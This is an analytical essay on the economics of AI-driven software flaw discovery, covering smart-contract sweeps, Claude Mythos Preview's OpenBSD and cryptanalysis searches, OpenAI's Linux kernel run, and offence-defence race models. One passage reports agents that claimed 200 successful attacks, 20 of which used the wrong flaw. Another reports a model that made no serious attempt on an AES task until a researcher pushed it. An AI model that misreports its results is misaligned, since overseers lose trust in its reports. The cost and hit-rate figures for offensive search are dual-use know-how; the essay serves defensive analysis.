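The best public figures on what an AI search costs come from software security. Researchers can run an AI system on real programs, count the flaws it finds and publish the total cost without publishing the flaws. Readers can then calculate a hit rate, a cost per success and sometimes a break-even probability. These figures cover only searches by researchers, so they don't measure what criminals do with the same kind of tool.

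### A sweep of 2,849 smart contracts

Smart contracts are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain, a public record of transactions maintained by many computers. Anyone can see how much money a contract controls, so an attacker can estimate the payoff before starting to search. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues in the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research training programmes tested whether AI agents could attack smart contracts at a profit. They ran every attack on a simulated copy of the blockchain, so nobody lost money.

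Xiao and colleagues started with the 9,437,874 contracts added to one blockchain between April and October 2025. Of these, 73,542 followed a common standard for digital tokens, 39,000 of those had traded at least once in September, and 23,500 of those had published source code. They then kept only the 2,849 with at least $1,000 available to trade, none of which had a known flaw.

These filters mostly picked out contracts that were worth attacking or cheap to examine, and did little to find ones likely to have a flaw. They still saved a lot of money, because examining all 9.4 million contracts at the same price per contract would have cost about $11.5 million.

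OpenAI's GPT-5 examined each of the 2,849 contracts once, at an average cost of $1.22 and a total cost of $3,476. It found two new flaws, which together yielded $3,694 in simulated revenue, for a profit of $218. The hit rate was 2/2,849, or 0.070%. This was slightly above the break-even probability of 0.066%, which is the average cost of $1.22 divided by the average payoff of $1,847.

That profit leaves out most of a real attacker's costs. The $3,476 covered use of the AI model but not the researchers' time. A thief would also have to hide the money and risk arrest. Another 8 cents in costs per contract would have wiped out the profit, and so would a 6% chance that somebody else would empty each contract first. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 also found two flaws worth the same amount, but Xiao and colleagues based their cost figures on GPT-5 because it was cheaper to run.

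Two hits are also too few to show whether such sweeps pay on average. The 95% confidence interval for the hit rate runs from about 0.009% to 0.25%. At the low end, a sweep of this size would lose about $3,000 on average, and at the high end it would make nearly $10,000. Even if the true rate were 0.070%, about 41% of such sweeps would find fewer than two flaws and, with typical payoffs, lose money.

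The payoff is just as uncertain. One of the two flaws was worth about $2,500 when the agents found it, but nearly $19,000 a few months earlier, when the contract held more money. Xiao and colleagues also tested agents on contracts that real attackers had robbed in 2025, and two flaws accounted for 92% of the money the agents could take. If payoffs are usually this uneven, a few sweeps will earn most of the money, and an average based on two flaws could be far too low or too high.

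Other people soon found both flaws. Xiao and colleagues got no reply from the first contract's developers. While they were arranging to rescue the funds, an anonymous volunteer recovered all the money at risk and returned it to its owners. The researchers found no way to contact the second contract's developer, and four days after the agents discovered the flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. Xiao and colleagues do not say whether either person used AI, but a thief running the same sweep would have had to compete with other searchers.

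Over about six months and four versions of Claude, the amount of text a model typically had to process for a successful attack fell by 70%, so an attacker could get 3.4 times as many successes for the same money. If the cost of every run fell by that factor, the break-even probability would drop to 0.019% and the same sweep would make about $2,700. However, the improvement was measured on contracts that the models managed to attack, while most of the $3,476 was spent on contracts where GPT-5 found nothing.

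### Why the cost of the whole campaign matters

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in April 2026, describes a larger search: about a thousand runs of the company's Claude Mythos Preview model on OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. The runs cost under $20,000 in total and turned up one especially serious 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings.

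The run that found the serious flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this price "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The cost of finding the flaw therefore also includes the runs that didn't find it.

An attacker deciding whether to begin therefore has to budget for failed runs too. At about $20 a run and one find this serious per thousand runs, the average cost of a success, c/p, is about $20,000, or 400 times the price of the successful run. This estimate is rough because it rests on a single find. An attacker who could use any of the several dozen other findings would pay perhaps several hundred dollars per finding.

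Some published prices are for finding flaws that the testers already knew about. The security company Xint, which sells AI testing, had seven AI models look for one serious flaw of this kind. According to Xint's *The falling cost of a hack*, the best model at first spent $350 without finding the flaw, but a model found it for $43 in July 2026 and another for about $4 in September. The tenfold fall in two months is informative because the target stayed the same. An attacker would expect to pay more than $4 to find a new flaw, since a real search also covers many places where there is nothing to find.

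Xiao and colleagues faced the same problem in another part of their study, where they gave ten models 405 contracts that attackers had already stolen from. Between them, the models successfully attacked 207, for $550 million in simulated revenue. The researchers did not calculate a profit, because they had chosen only contracts with a flaw.

The OpenBSD search also followed an order much like the one Weitzman's rule recommends. Carlini and colleagues first asked the model to rate every file in a program from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw, then searched the files in order, starting with the highest-rated. Each agent worked on a different file so that hundreds of them would not all find the same flaw. They do not report how many flaws came from low-rated files, so it is hard to tell how much money the ratings saved.

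Testing ideas is unusually cheap in software. For the type of flaw that Carlini and colleagues mostly looked for, an automatic tool can separate real flaws from mistaken reports. They sent 112 reports from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to the makers of the Firefox browser, and all of them were genuine.

But after finding a flaw, an attacker usually has to turn it into a working attack. Opus 4.6 did this with Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Carlini and colleagues repeated the test. Before Mythos Preview, an attacker relying on AI could have found flaws cheaply but been unable to use most of them. Few attackers could have bought access to Mythos Preview at Anthropic's prices in April, because the company at first gave it only to selected partners and software developers.

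### An expensive long shot

Some searches cost far more, and their results are much less certain. HAWK is a method of signing digital messages, designed to be safe from quantum computers. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes it as experimental. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The search took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The only researcher working with the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

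A thief would have had no reason to pay for that search, because nobody was using HAWK to protect anything and its larger keys remain impractical to attack. The search was useful to Anthropic's researchers because they wanted to know what the model could do and whether the proposed standard was sound. Legitimate researchers with large budgets may therefore try some searches that are unlikely to succeed before criminals have any reason to.

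HAWK's weakness seems to have been missed more because nobody had pursued this line of attack far enough than because finding it required a great new idea. According to the blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the attack extended well-known tools that were "lying around" and used no fundamentally new mathematics. The experts who reviewed HAWK had those tools too, but they had limited time and other candidates to examine.

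A wrong guess about the chance of success can also stop a search. Two copies of Mythos Preview investigated the main idea behind the HAWK attack. One dismissed it too early as infeasible, but the other made it work. In a second project, on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, the model at first made no serious attempt, on the grounds that nobody could improve on the best existing attack. After a researcher told it several times to look for something new, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, although this does not threaten the full cipher. Such mistakes matter less when search is cheap, because the searcher can try some approaches that look hopeless.

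The AES project also cost about $100,000 in AI use, not counting the work of checking the attack. The model took a week to find the attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because they could run it from start to finish on a small example.

Anthropic also doesn't say how many similar searches failed. It later found attacks on weakened versions of other ciphers and some small improvements to existing attacks, but a success rate can't be calculated from successes alone. If each search cost $100,000 and one in five succeeded, the average cost per success would be $500,000.

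### Prices in late 2026

By late 2026 researchers were finding far more flaws at once. *Revelio* (2026), a small academic example, describes an AI system that found 19 previously unknown flaws in widely used kinds of software for about $300, or $16 each.

In October, OpenAI ran a much larger search on the Linux kernel, which Android phones and most cloud computers use. *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that a single run cost $1.2 million and found and confirmed 948 flaws. Each flaw could give someone with an ordinary user account full control of the computer.

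Markovic (2026) reports in *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* that AI agents first narrowed the search to the roughly 7% of the code that ordinary users could reach and that mattered for security. Other agents found 2,308 possible flaws there in 12 hours, and OpenAI's system reproduced 1,724 of them. It then built working attacks for 948 distinct flaws, or 41% of the original candidates, at an average cost of about $1,280 each.

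| Search | Cost of AI use | Result | Average cost per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart contracts (Xiao and colleagues) | $3,476 | 2 profitable attacks in simulation | $1,738 |
| OpenBSD (Carlini and colleagues) | Under $20,000 | Several dozen findings | Several hundred dollars |
| Various programs (*Revelio*) | $300 | 19 flaws | $16 |
| Linux kernel (OpenAI) | $1.2 million | 948 flaws with working attacks | $1,280 |

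The table doesn't show how prices changed over time, because the researchers searched different software and counted different things as a success. A flaw alone is worth less to an attacker than a tested attack. The results also need checking. In an early run of OpenAI's system, agents claimed 200 successful attacks, but human reviewers found that 20 had used a different flaw from the one the agent was supposed to use.

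These prices are close to the range in which Carlini, Nasr and colleagues argued in 2025 that criminals would start to attack little-used software. In their hypothetical example, an obscure program was worth $1,000 to an attacker. A flaw at $16 would cost far less than that, but a working attack at $1,280 would still lose money. An obscure program is probably easier to attack than Linux, so the price may be lower, but nobody has published a comparable sweep of neglected software.

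The average cost of $1,280 per flaw can also mislead an attacker who wants only one. That attacker would stop at the first success instead of paying $1.2 million for 948 flaws that mostly do the same job. The first flaw might cost less than the average if the easiest ones come first, or more if most of the initial sorting has to happen before any flaw turns up. Additional flaws are worth far less to a single attacker than the first, but a defender has reason to care about all of them.

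In a sample of 166 attacks from OpenAI's run, researchers counted ten techniques that were new to them and to outside specialists. Cheap search can therefore lead to new methods as well as more flaws of a familiar kind, at least when a leading company pays for the search and uses a model it has not released.

### What attackers have done so far

*The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the number of software flaws disclosed each month doubled during 2026, and that half of the flaws AI discovered could let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer.

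It is less clear how quickly attackers responded. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded in September that AI was measurably changing both how fast flaws were discovered and how fast attackers used them. But at the start of November, British officials said that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in discoveries (Martin, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Both statements could be true if attackers were using flaws sooner without using many more of them.

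Three weeks later the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on computer security, said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency found attackers combining software designed for authorised security testing with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. These attackers were faster and more persistent than people working without such tools, searched more exhaustively and spent less.

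But the agency also said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Organisations could have prevented nearly all the attacks by following standard security advice. This fits the NCSC's 2025 forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, which predicted more attacks on systems whose owners had not installed security fixes. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* quotes the NCSC's prediction that AI would enhance existing methods "rather than creating novel threat vectors".

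Weitzman's rule would predict a lack of novelty while old methods still work. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. If payoffs stay the same and all costs fall together, attackers still try long shots last. An attacker who can get in with a password that somebody forgot to remove doesn't need to pay for a new technique.

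However, the NCSC's evidence comes largely from incidents that organisations have noticed and reported, so it captures some attacks better than others. The AI tools now in use are noisy, so they are easy to detect, but the agency warns that future ones may be designed for stealth. Its figures are least likely to include quiet attacks that use new methods.

### Why capability does not settle adoption

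Attackers don't adopt every technique that works in a test. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) criticise researchers for treating a model's benchmark score as a measure of danger. An estimate of risk must also account for how often attackers will use an ability and how much harm they will do with it.

They expect attackers to adopt an AI tool more readily if it cuts the cost of existing attacks, lets them attack many targets at once, needs little expertise or helps them get past defences. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in email fraud in 2023, the first full year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, although such fraud seemed a good candidate on all these counts because language models can write fluent messages for almost nothing. Another organisation's count fell suddenly that spring, which it attributed to the closure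 of a service that gave away web addresses.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited the fraudsters, and add that researchers may have tested the wrong skill. Herley has argued that some scammers write implausible messages so that only the most gullible people reply, and fluent prose wouldn't help them do that. Slow adoption is another possible explanation, and the figures end in 2024, well before today's AI agents.

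Image recognition is an older example. Since 2013 researchers have published thousands of papers on subtly altered images that fool AI systems, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case in which criminals had used the mathematical techniques from that research to cause harm. People who wanted to fool a camera generally did something simple, like wearing a mask, so a more sophisticated method gained them little.

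One objection to this argument is that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous, so researchers should test many of them as an early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that their own list is incomplete but reply that researchers can't study everything and need a way to set priorities. They also noted in January 2025 that AI hacking agents often required custom software and great skill to build, and that attackers might adopt them more widely if that changed. Less than two years later, the NCSC described ready-made tools and cheap models, so ease of use seems to have mattered about as they expected.

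They also asked researchers to publish economic figures alongside test scores, as Xiao and colleagues later did. Readers can use those figures to judge whether an attack could be profitable, but not whether it would be more profitable than an attacker's existing methods, which is what matters to someone who already makes a living from crime.

### New places to look and new methods

The claim that cheap search opens new avenues covers both new methods and familiar methods used in new places. The evidence for new methods is weaker, but attackers are already using familiar ones in new places. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years and which an attacker can now find in minutes. Searching every organisation for one used to be a poor use of a skilled person's time, just as searching the hotel storeroom was a poor bet at $5. Organisations whose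 mistakes nobody had bothered to look for are now exposed to this old method. Richard Horne, the agency's head, similarly blames the growing risk on weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long, not on new kinds of attack.

Evidence for new methods, including the HAWK attack and the ten unfamiliar techniques in OpenAI's sample, comes almost entirely from researchers. On 1 December, NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the models themselves had improved sharply. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two of them had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, even though it contained no planted flaw.

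Attackers may not have followed because they lack models this capable, or because the old weaknesses still pay well enough. If they lack the models, new methods should become more common once similar models are cheap and openly available, whatever defenders do. If they aren't exploring because the old weaknesses still pay, new methods should appear first against organisations that have fixed the familiar problems but remain very valuable targets.

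## Defenders searching the same software

Cheaper search also helps the people who maintain a program. If they find a flaw before an attacker does, they can remove it. Cheaper search helps both sides find flaws faster, so it need not favour the attacker.

### A race for one flaw

Majumdar and Chavan (2026) model this race in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*. The defender moves first and chooses two rates. The discovery rate, m, is the hazard rate at which the defender finds and fixes the flaw before anyone has used it. The repair rate, u, is the hazard rate at which the defender ends an attack that has already succeeded, so a successful attack lasts 1/u on average.

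The attacker sees both rates and chooses an amount of search effort, a. Each unit of effort costs c, paid up front, and adds r to the attacker's hazard rate. A successful attack earns v per unit of time until the defender ends it. The attacker wins the race with probability ra/(ra + m), so the expected profit is

(v/u) × ra/(ra + m) − ca

Each extra unit of effort raises the chance of winning by less than the one before. The attacker's best choice is to add effort until the next unit would cost more than it earns. The chance that the attacker wins is then

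1 − √(mu / (vr/c))

If mu is at least vr/c, the attacker does best to give up.

Suppose v is 4 and the other quantities are all 1. Then vr/c is 4 and the chance of a successful attack is 50%. If AI cuts the attacker's cost to a quarter, vr/c rises to 16 and the chance rises to 75%. Each unit of effort is no more productive, but the attacker now buys three units instead of one. To bring the chance back to 50%, the defender must quadruple mu.

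| Discovery rate m | Repair rate u | Chance of a successful attack | Average time under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 75% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 4 | 50% | 0.125 |

Defenders prevent attacks equally well in the last three rows, but faster repair shortens the attacks that succeed. The average in the last column counts races that the defender wins as zero.

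### If the defender's costs fall too

Majumdar and Chavan also let the defender decide how much protection to buy. In one experiment, a unit of discovery costs the defender 0.6, a unit of repair speed costs 1.2, and an attack does 8 units of damage per unit of time. When the attacker's cost is 1, the defender does best to buy enough protection to make the attacker give up. When the attacker's cost falls to 0.25, buying enough to deter the attack is no longer worth the money, so the defender buys only some protection, mostly faster repair, and accepts a 58% chance of a successful attack.

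In that experiment, only the attacker's costs fall. If the defender's cost of discovery also fell to a quarter, it would again be worth buying enough protection to make the attacker give up. More generally, if the defender is paying for extra discovery but attacks continue, the chance of a successful attack is

1 − L / (2k × vr/c)

where L is the damage per unit of time and k is the defender's cost per unit of discovery. If AI divides both k and c by the same number, the chance stays the same. So for a defender in this position, cheap search helps the attacker only if it cuts the attacker's costs by more than it cuts the defender's cost of finding and fixing flaws.

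### The model's assumptions

In the model, one attacker and one defender search independently for a single flaw, each at a constant hazard rate. Every repair works, and the attacker knows how fast the defender is. Majumdar and Chavan designed the model for attacks on AI systems, such as malicious instructions hidden in a document, and chose their numbers for illustration.

The result also depends on the attacker paying up front, like the firms in Loury's patent race. An attacker who rents AI by the hour can stop paying when the defender fixes the flaw. If c is instead a cost per unit of time, searching is profitable whenever vr/c exceeds u, however large m is. A defender who searches faster still wins more races, but only faster repair now discourages the attacker from entering them.

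### When both sides search more

A real program has many flaws, and an attacker may need only one that the defender has missed. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In its models of both ground invasions and attacks using undiscovered software flaws, extra investment on both sides helps attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

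Garfinkel and Dafoe compare the defender to a country building a wall along its border. The wall does little good until it is complete, because the invader can go around it. In 1940 Germany avoided France's Maginot Line by invading through Belgium, where the line did not extend. France seems to have left the line unfinished partly because of the cost, so Garfinkel and Dafoe think doubling both sides' resources might have favoured France.

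Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find the same share of them. The defender fixes every flaw it finds before the attacker can use it.

| Share of the flaws each side finds | Chance that the attacker finds one the defender missed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 50% | Nearly 100% |
| 99% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 10% |

Defenders gain from further search only once both sides are finding more than half the flaws, and they must find almost all of them to be fairly safe. The blog post *Vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed* argues that searchers have so far sampled only a small part of a very large body of software. It predicts that AI will make the search much denser and eventually favour defenders, after a difficult period in 2026 and 2027 while people are slow to install fixes.

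Defenders can finish sooner if one repair removes a whole family of flaws. Majumdar and Chavan consider a defender who tests possible attacks at random. If there are 1,000 attacks and each needs its own repair, their formula gives an average of about 7,500 tests to block them all. If the attacks fall into 100 families of ten, and one repair blocks a whole family, the average is about 520. But if new software keeps adding flaws, some may always remain, even if the defender eventually fixes each one.

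### Fixes that users have not installed

In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, Lohn and Jackson (2022) concluded from mathematical models that better ways of finding flaws could help attackers more than defenders. In the models above, a fix protects everyone at once, but in practice an attacker can still use the flaw against anyone who hasn't installed the fix.

CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published the work, gives some of the results in a one-page summary, *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*. If AI could write both attacks and fixes instantly, 30% more systems would be exposed after 100 days than without those technologies. If users installed fixes five times as fast, the peak number of exposed flaws would fall by about 25%. Lohn and Jackson made these estimates before today's AI agents existed, but these agents have not removed the delay between releasing a fix and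 installing it.

### Attackers who adapt to defences

*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) gives another reason why equal investment might not help both sides equally. In its model, AI strengthens attacks and also makes the defender's AI less effective, for example by helping attackers avoid detection.

Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of success. In Bono's formula, doubling the attacker's strength raises the chance to 18%, and doubling the defender's strength brings it back to 10%. If the attacker's AI also halves the benefit of the defender's AI, the chance rises to 13%. The more a defender has invested, the more an attacker gains by undermining that investment.

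Bono doubts that defenders can solve this by using AI to attack their own systems. They can find flaws that way, but unlike attackers, they have to fix the flaws without breaking anything or shutting down a service that people need.

The number of systems to defend also matters. Suppose that with one system, a unit of spending on attack has half as much effect as a unit of spending on defence. If the defender has ten systems, divides a fixed capacity for analysing warnings equally among them, and learns nothing about one system from attacks on another, the attacker's unit has five times as much effect as the defender's. If every warning is fully useful for all ten systems, the ratio of attack effect to defence effect stays at one half. If warnings are only half as useful on other systems, the ratio is 0.91, which still slightly favours the defender.

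Bono therefore thinks that organisations should share more information about attacks. Each has too little reason to share it, because much of the benefit goes to others. They may also spend too much on private defences that merely send the attacker to somebody else. Bono argues for these last two points informally, without deriving them from a model with many defenders.

The four accounts disagree mostly because they assume different things about what happens after a discovery. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to gain once they can cover nearly every weak point. Bono lets the number of weak points grow and the attacker adapt, so defenders may never reach that coverage. Majumdar and Chavan assume that whoever finds the flaw and acts on it first wins, while Lohn and Jackson follow what happens as users slowly install the fix. The evidence on shared discoveries and repair times helps show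 which assumptions are realistic.

### How often searchers find the same flaw

A defender who removes a flaw stops an attacker only if the attacker would have found that flaw. Suppose an attacker's search would turn up ten usable flaws, and the defender has a one-in-three chance of having already fixed each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one flaw remains is over 99.99%. Even if the defender had a 90% chance of having fixed each flaw, the chance that at least one remains would be about 65%. Defenders therefore benefit when attackers use the same AI models and search the same places, provided the defenders look first.

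Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws with today's AI. Bagnall estimates that people report perhaps a third of valid Samba bugs more than once, but that covers only people who report what they find. Carlini and colleagues found many flaws that were ten or twenty years old, which suggests that overlap used to be low, at least among people who reported flaws, though others may have found them earlier and kept quiet.

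One hobbyist's experience also suggests low overlap between searches. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) describes fixing everything an OpenAI security tool found early in the year. In October, Anthropic's scanner sent 372 more reports about the same program, and pancake found no false alarms among them. But the second search came months later and used a different model, so it doesn't show how much two simultaneous searches would overlap.

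VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that entries marked as duplicates in Anthropic's public list of flaws rose from two to 1,670 in two months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of the company's own findings, so the increase shows that Anthropic found the same flaws repeatedly, not that different searchers did. This contradicts the security company's interpretation that other people had found and fixed the flaws first.

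Searchers can also find the same flaw because one gives the other a hint. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes publicly proposing a fix for a widely available software library. Within minutes, somebody was testing Madhavapeddy's web server for the flaw. Madhavapeddy also found that AI agents could locate the flaw from a rough idea of what it was. In Majumdar and Chavan's terms, a public fix can suddenly raise the attacker's r before most users are safe.

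### The repair backlog

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues wrote that maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws found by Mythos Preview. Both the share fixed and the number awaiting a fix have risen since. According to Anthropic (2026), by 2 November its models had found 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software. The company had reported 5,087 of them to 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629, which is 12% of those reported and 1.7% of all the candidates.

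By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 fixes, according to figures quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Over the next 164 days, reports rose by about 21 a day and fixes by about three. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the existing reports, even if no more arrived. The comparison between May and November is rough because Anthropic removed some duplicates from its November totals.

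Part of the backlog is at Anthropic, which has too few people to check and report everything its models find. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws as real by November, but the company had sent maintainers only 1,862 reports checked this way. It sent them another 3,225 without this check, so some of those may be false alarms. Maintainers are also short of time, and Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions* reports that several asked Anthropic to slow down.

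These figures may make the situation look worse than it is. Some flaws are recent, and Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* explains that the industry's usual deadline for publishing a new one is about 90 days. Many of the reports may also be unimportant. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, had decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not security flaws, rated six as minor and not yet judged the other nine. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the totals leave out flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and fix in their own software.

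VulnCheck also found evidence that attackers had used only two of 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. That could mean defenders fixed most of them in time, or that attackers had easier ways in. The count doesn't cover flaws that are still secret.

The backlog matters to the race because m measures how fast defenders both find and fix a flaw. Suppose a defender takes an average of 12 months to find a flaw and three months to fix it. If AI makes finding flaws 100 times faster, the total falls from 15 months to just over three, so m rises only about fivefold. If the attacker's search also becomes 100 times cheaper, a 50% chance of a successful attack becomes about 89%. The 89% is approximate because the calculation treats the two delays as a single hazard rate.

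Money and staff can shorten the second delay. According to pancake, who maintains a program of more than a million lines almost alone, over 100 developers worked on Firefox for about two months before it released a version with 271 fixes for flaws that Mythos had found. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. TNW (2026) reports that the fund will pay for repairs, for automating them and for designs that prevent whole classes of attack. A person still has to approve every fix that Anthropic's scanning tool proposes.

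Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, but say the transition may be "tumultuous". They point to older tools that test programs with huge numbers of random inputs. People feared these tools would help attackers, which they did, but the tools are now an important part of defence. Unlike those tools, AI finds flaws much faster than many projects can fix them.

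### Software that nobody maintains

If nobody maintains a program, m may be close to zero. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, an attacker then wins almost every race with little effort. When vr/c is 4, u is 1 and m is 0.01, an attack has a 95% chance of success, and the attacker puts in less than a fifth as much effort as when m is 1.

Such a program may be safe only because it isn't worth attacking. Suppose m and u are both 0.1, so mu is 0.01. If the program is worth so little that vr/c is 0.005, the attacker gives up. If the cost of search falls to a quarter of what it was, vr/c rises to 0.02 and the chance of a successful attack goes from zero to 29%. A well-maintained program worth the same amount would still be safe.

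Carlini, Nasr and colleagues raised the same concern about little-used software. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in an abandoned program, but somebody has to write the fix and persuade users to install it. Otherwise, users can protect themselves only by replacing the program or isolating it from attackers.

Organisations that are slow to install fixes can remain vulnerable even if their software is well maintained. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) calls those that lag behind in security "trailing-edge organizations". A hospital that takes a year to install a fix gets little benefit from a defender having written it in a day. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* describes how one AI system's discovery can quickly reach everyone who uses the affected software, but this advantage depends on those users installing the fix.

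### Multiplying the chances along an attack

Finding a flaw is often only one step in an attack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate the risk from whole attacks. For each of nine scenarios, they calculated the expected damage per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.

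They break the chance of success into steps, such as getting into a network and running a harmful program there. They then multiply the chances of completing each step, given success in the step before, because the attacker has to complete them all. If an attack has four steps, each with a 50% chance, it succeeds 6.25% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 60%, the attack succeeds about 13% of the time. That more than doubles the risk, even before counting the additional attackers AI attracts.

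To estimate AI's effect, Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts how each number would change if an AI system could solve particular test problems. The experts did this for one scenario, in which criminals lock a small company's files and demand money. Language models playing experts made the estimates for the other eight. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available in 2025 increased the estimated risk. No single factor explained most of the increase across all nine.

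The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the damage than about the chances of success. The language models' estimates of those chances were usually within 6 percentage points of the experts', but their estimates of quantities were sometimes up to 70% lower. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and publish them partly so that other experts can say which ones they think are wrong.

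This method is better suited to familiar attacks than to new ones. Murray and colleagues preferred scenarios that had been common in the past, and used past incidents to estimate the risk without AI. The method can still account for a new technique for a familiar step. If the usual technique works half the time and an attacker can also try an independent one that works 10% of the time, the chance of completing the step rises to 55%. But an entirely new kind of attack has no record of past attempts, and the steps it needs may be unknown. If analysts leave it out for lack of data, they in effect treat its risk as zero.

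## What uplift trials measure and what they miss

Murray and colleagues had to rely on estimates from experts, or from language models standing in for them, of how much AI would improve each step of a cyberattack. An uplift trial measures this kind of improvement directly. Researchers choose a task, give one group of people an AI system and another group the same resources without it, and compare how many people in each group succeed. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a computer security trial with 157 participants, commissioned by the UK AI Security Institute. Most of the detailed public results from uplift trials come from biology.

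### One probability in a longer sum

Suppose people make n₁ attempts a year at one avenue, each with success probability p₁, n₂ attempts at a second avenue with probability p₂, and so on. The expected number of successes is

n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + n₃p₃ + …

with a term for every avenue that anybody tries. Because this is an average, it holds even if attempts tend to succeed or fail together.

An uplift trial estimates how much AI changes the probability that an attempt along one avenue succeeds. The researchers choose the avenue and decide how many people will try it. They provide the equipment and often pay the participants, who therefore bear almost none of the cost that might otherwise deter them. So the trial can't show whether AI would lead more people to make an attempt, or which other avenues they would consider.

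Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, estimated that AI made success at a typical laboratory task 1.42 times as likely. Suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack that has a 1% chance of working, so one succeeds on average. If AI raises the chance to 1.42%, an average of 1.42 succeed. If AI also doubles the number of attempts, the average rises to 2.84, but a trial would still measure only the 1.42-fold increase in the chance of success per attempt.

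Now suppose another 100 people try an avenue nobody had tried before, each with a 0.5% chance of success. They add half a success a year, for a total of 3.34. Successes on the new avenue have risen from zero, so no ratio can describe the increase. Researchers could run a trial on that avenue only if they already knew about it.

Multiplying uplift by attempts can also exaggerate the danger. If the second hundred people are half as likely to succeed as the first, the known avenue produces 2.13 successes instead of 2.84. Some attackers may switch from the known avenue to the new one. A risk model, such as one by the research organisation GovAI, needs separate estimates of the number of attempts and their chance of success.

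### Novices in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran their trial in summer 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of these, 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

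The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

The more widely quoted figure of 1.42 is an estimate of the effect on a typical task of this kind. Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues later produced this estimate by fitting a statistical model to all five tasks together. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62. If attempts doubled and the figure for one task applied to a whole attack, the number of successes would rise by a factor of between 1.5 and 5.2.

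AI seems to have helped people make progress even when they didn't finish. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. People with AI were also more likely to start the tasks, which is the closest the trial came to measuring an effect on attempts.

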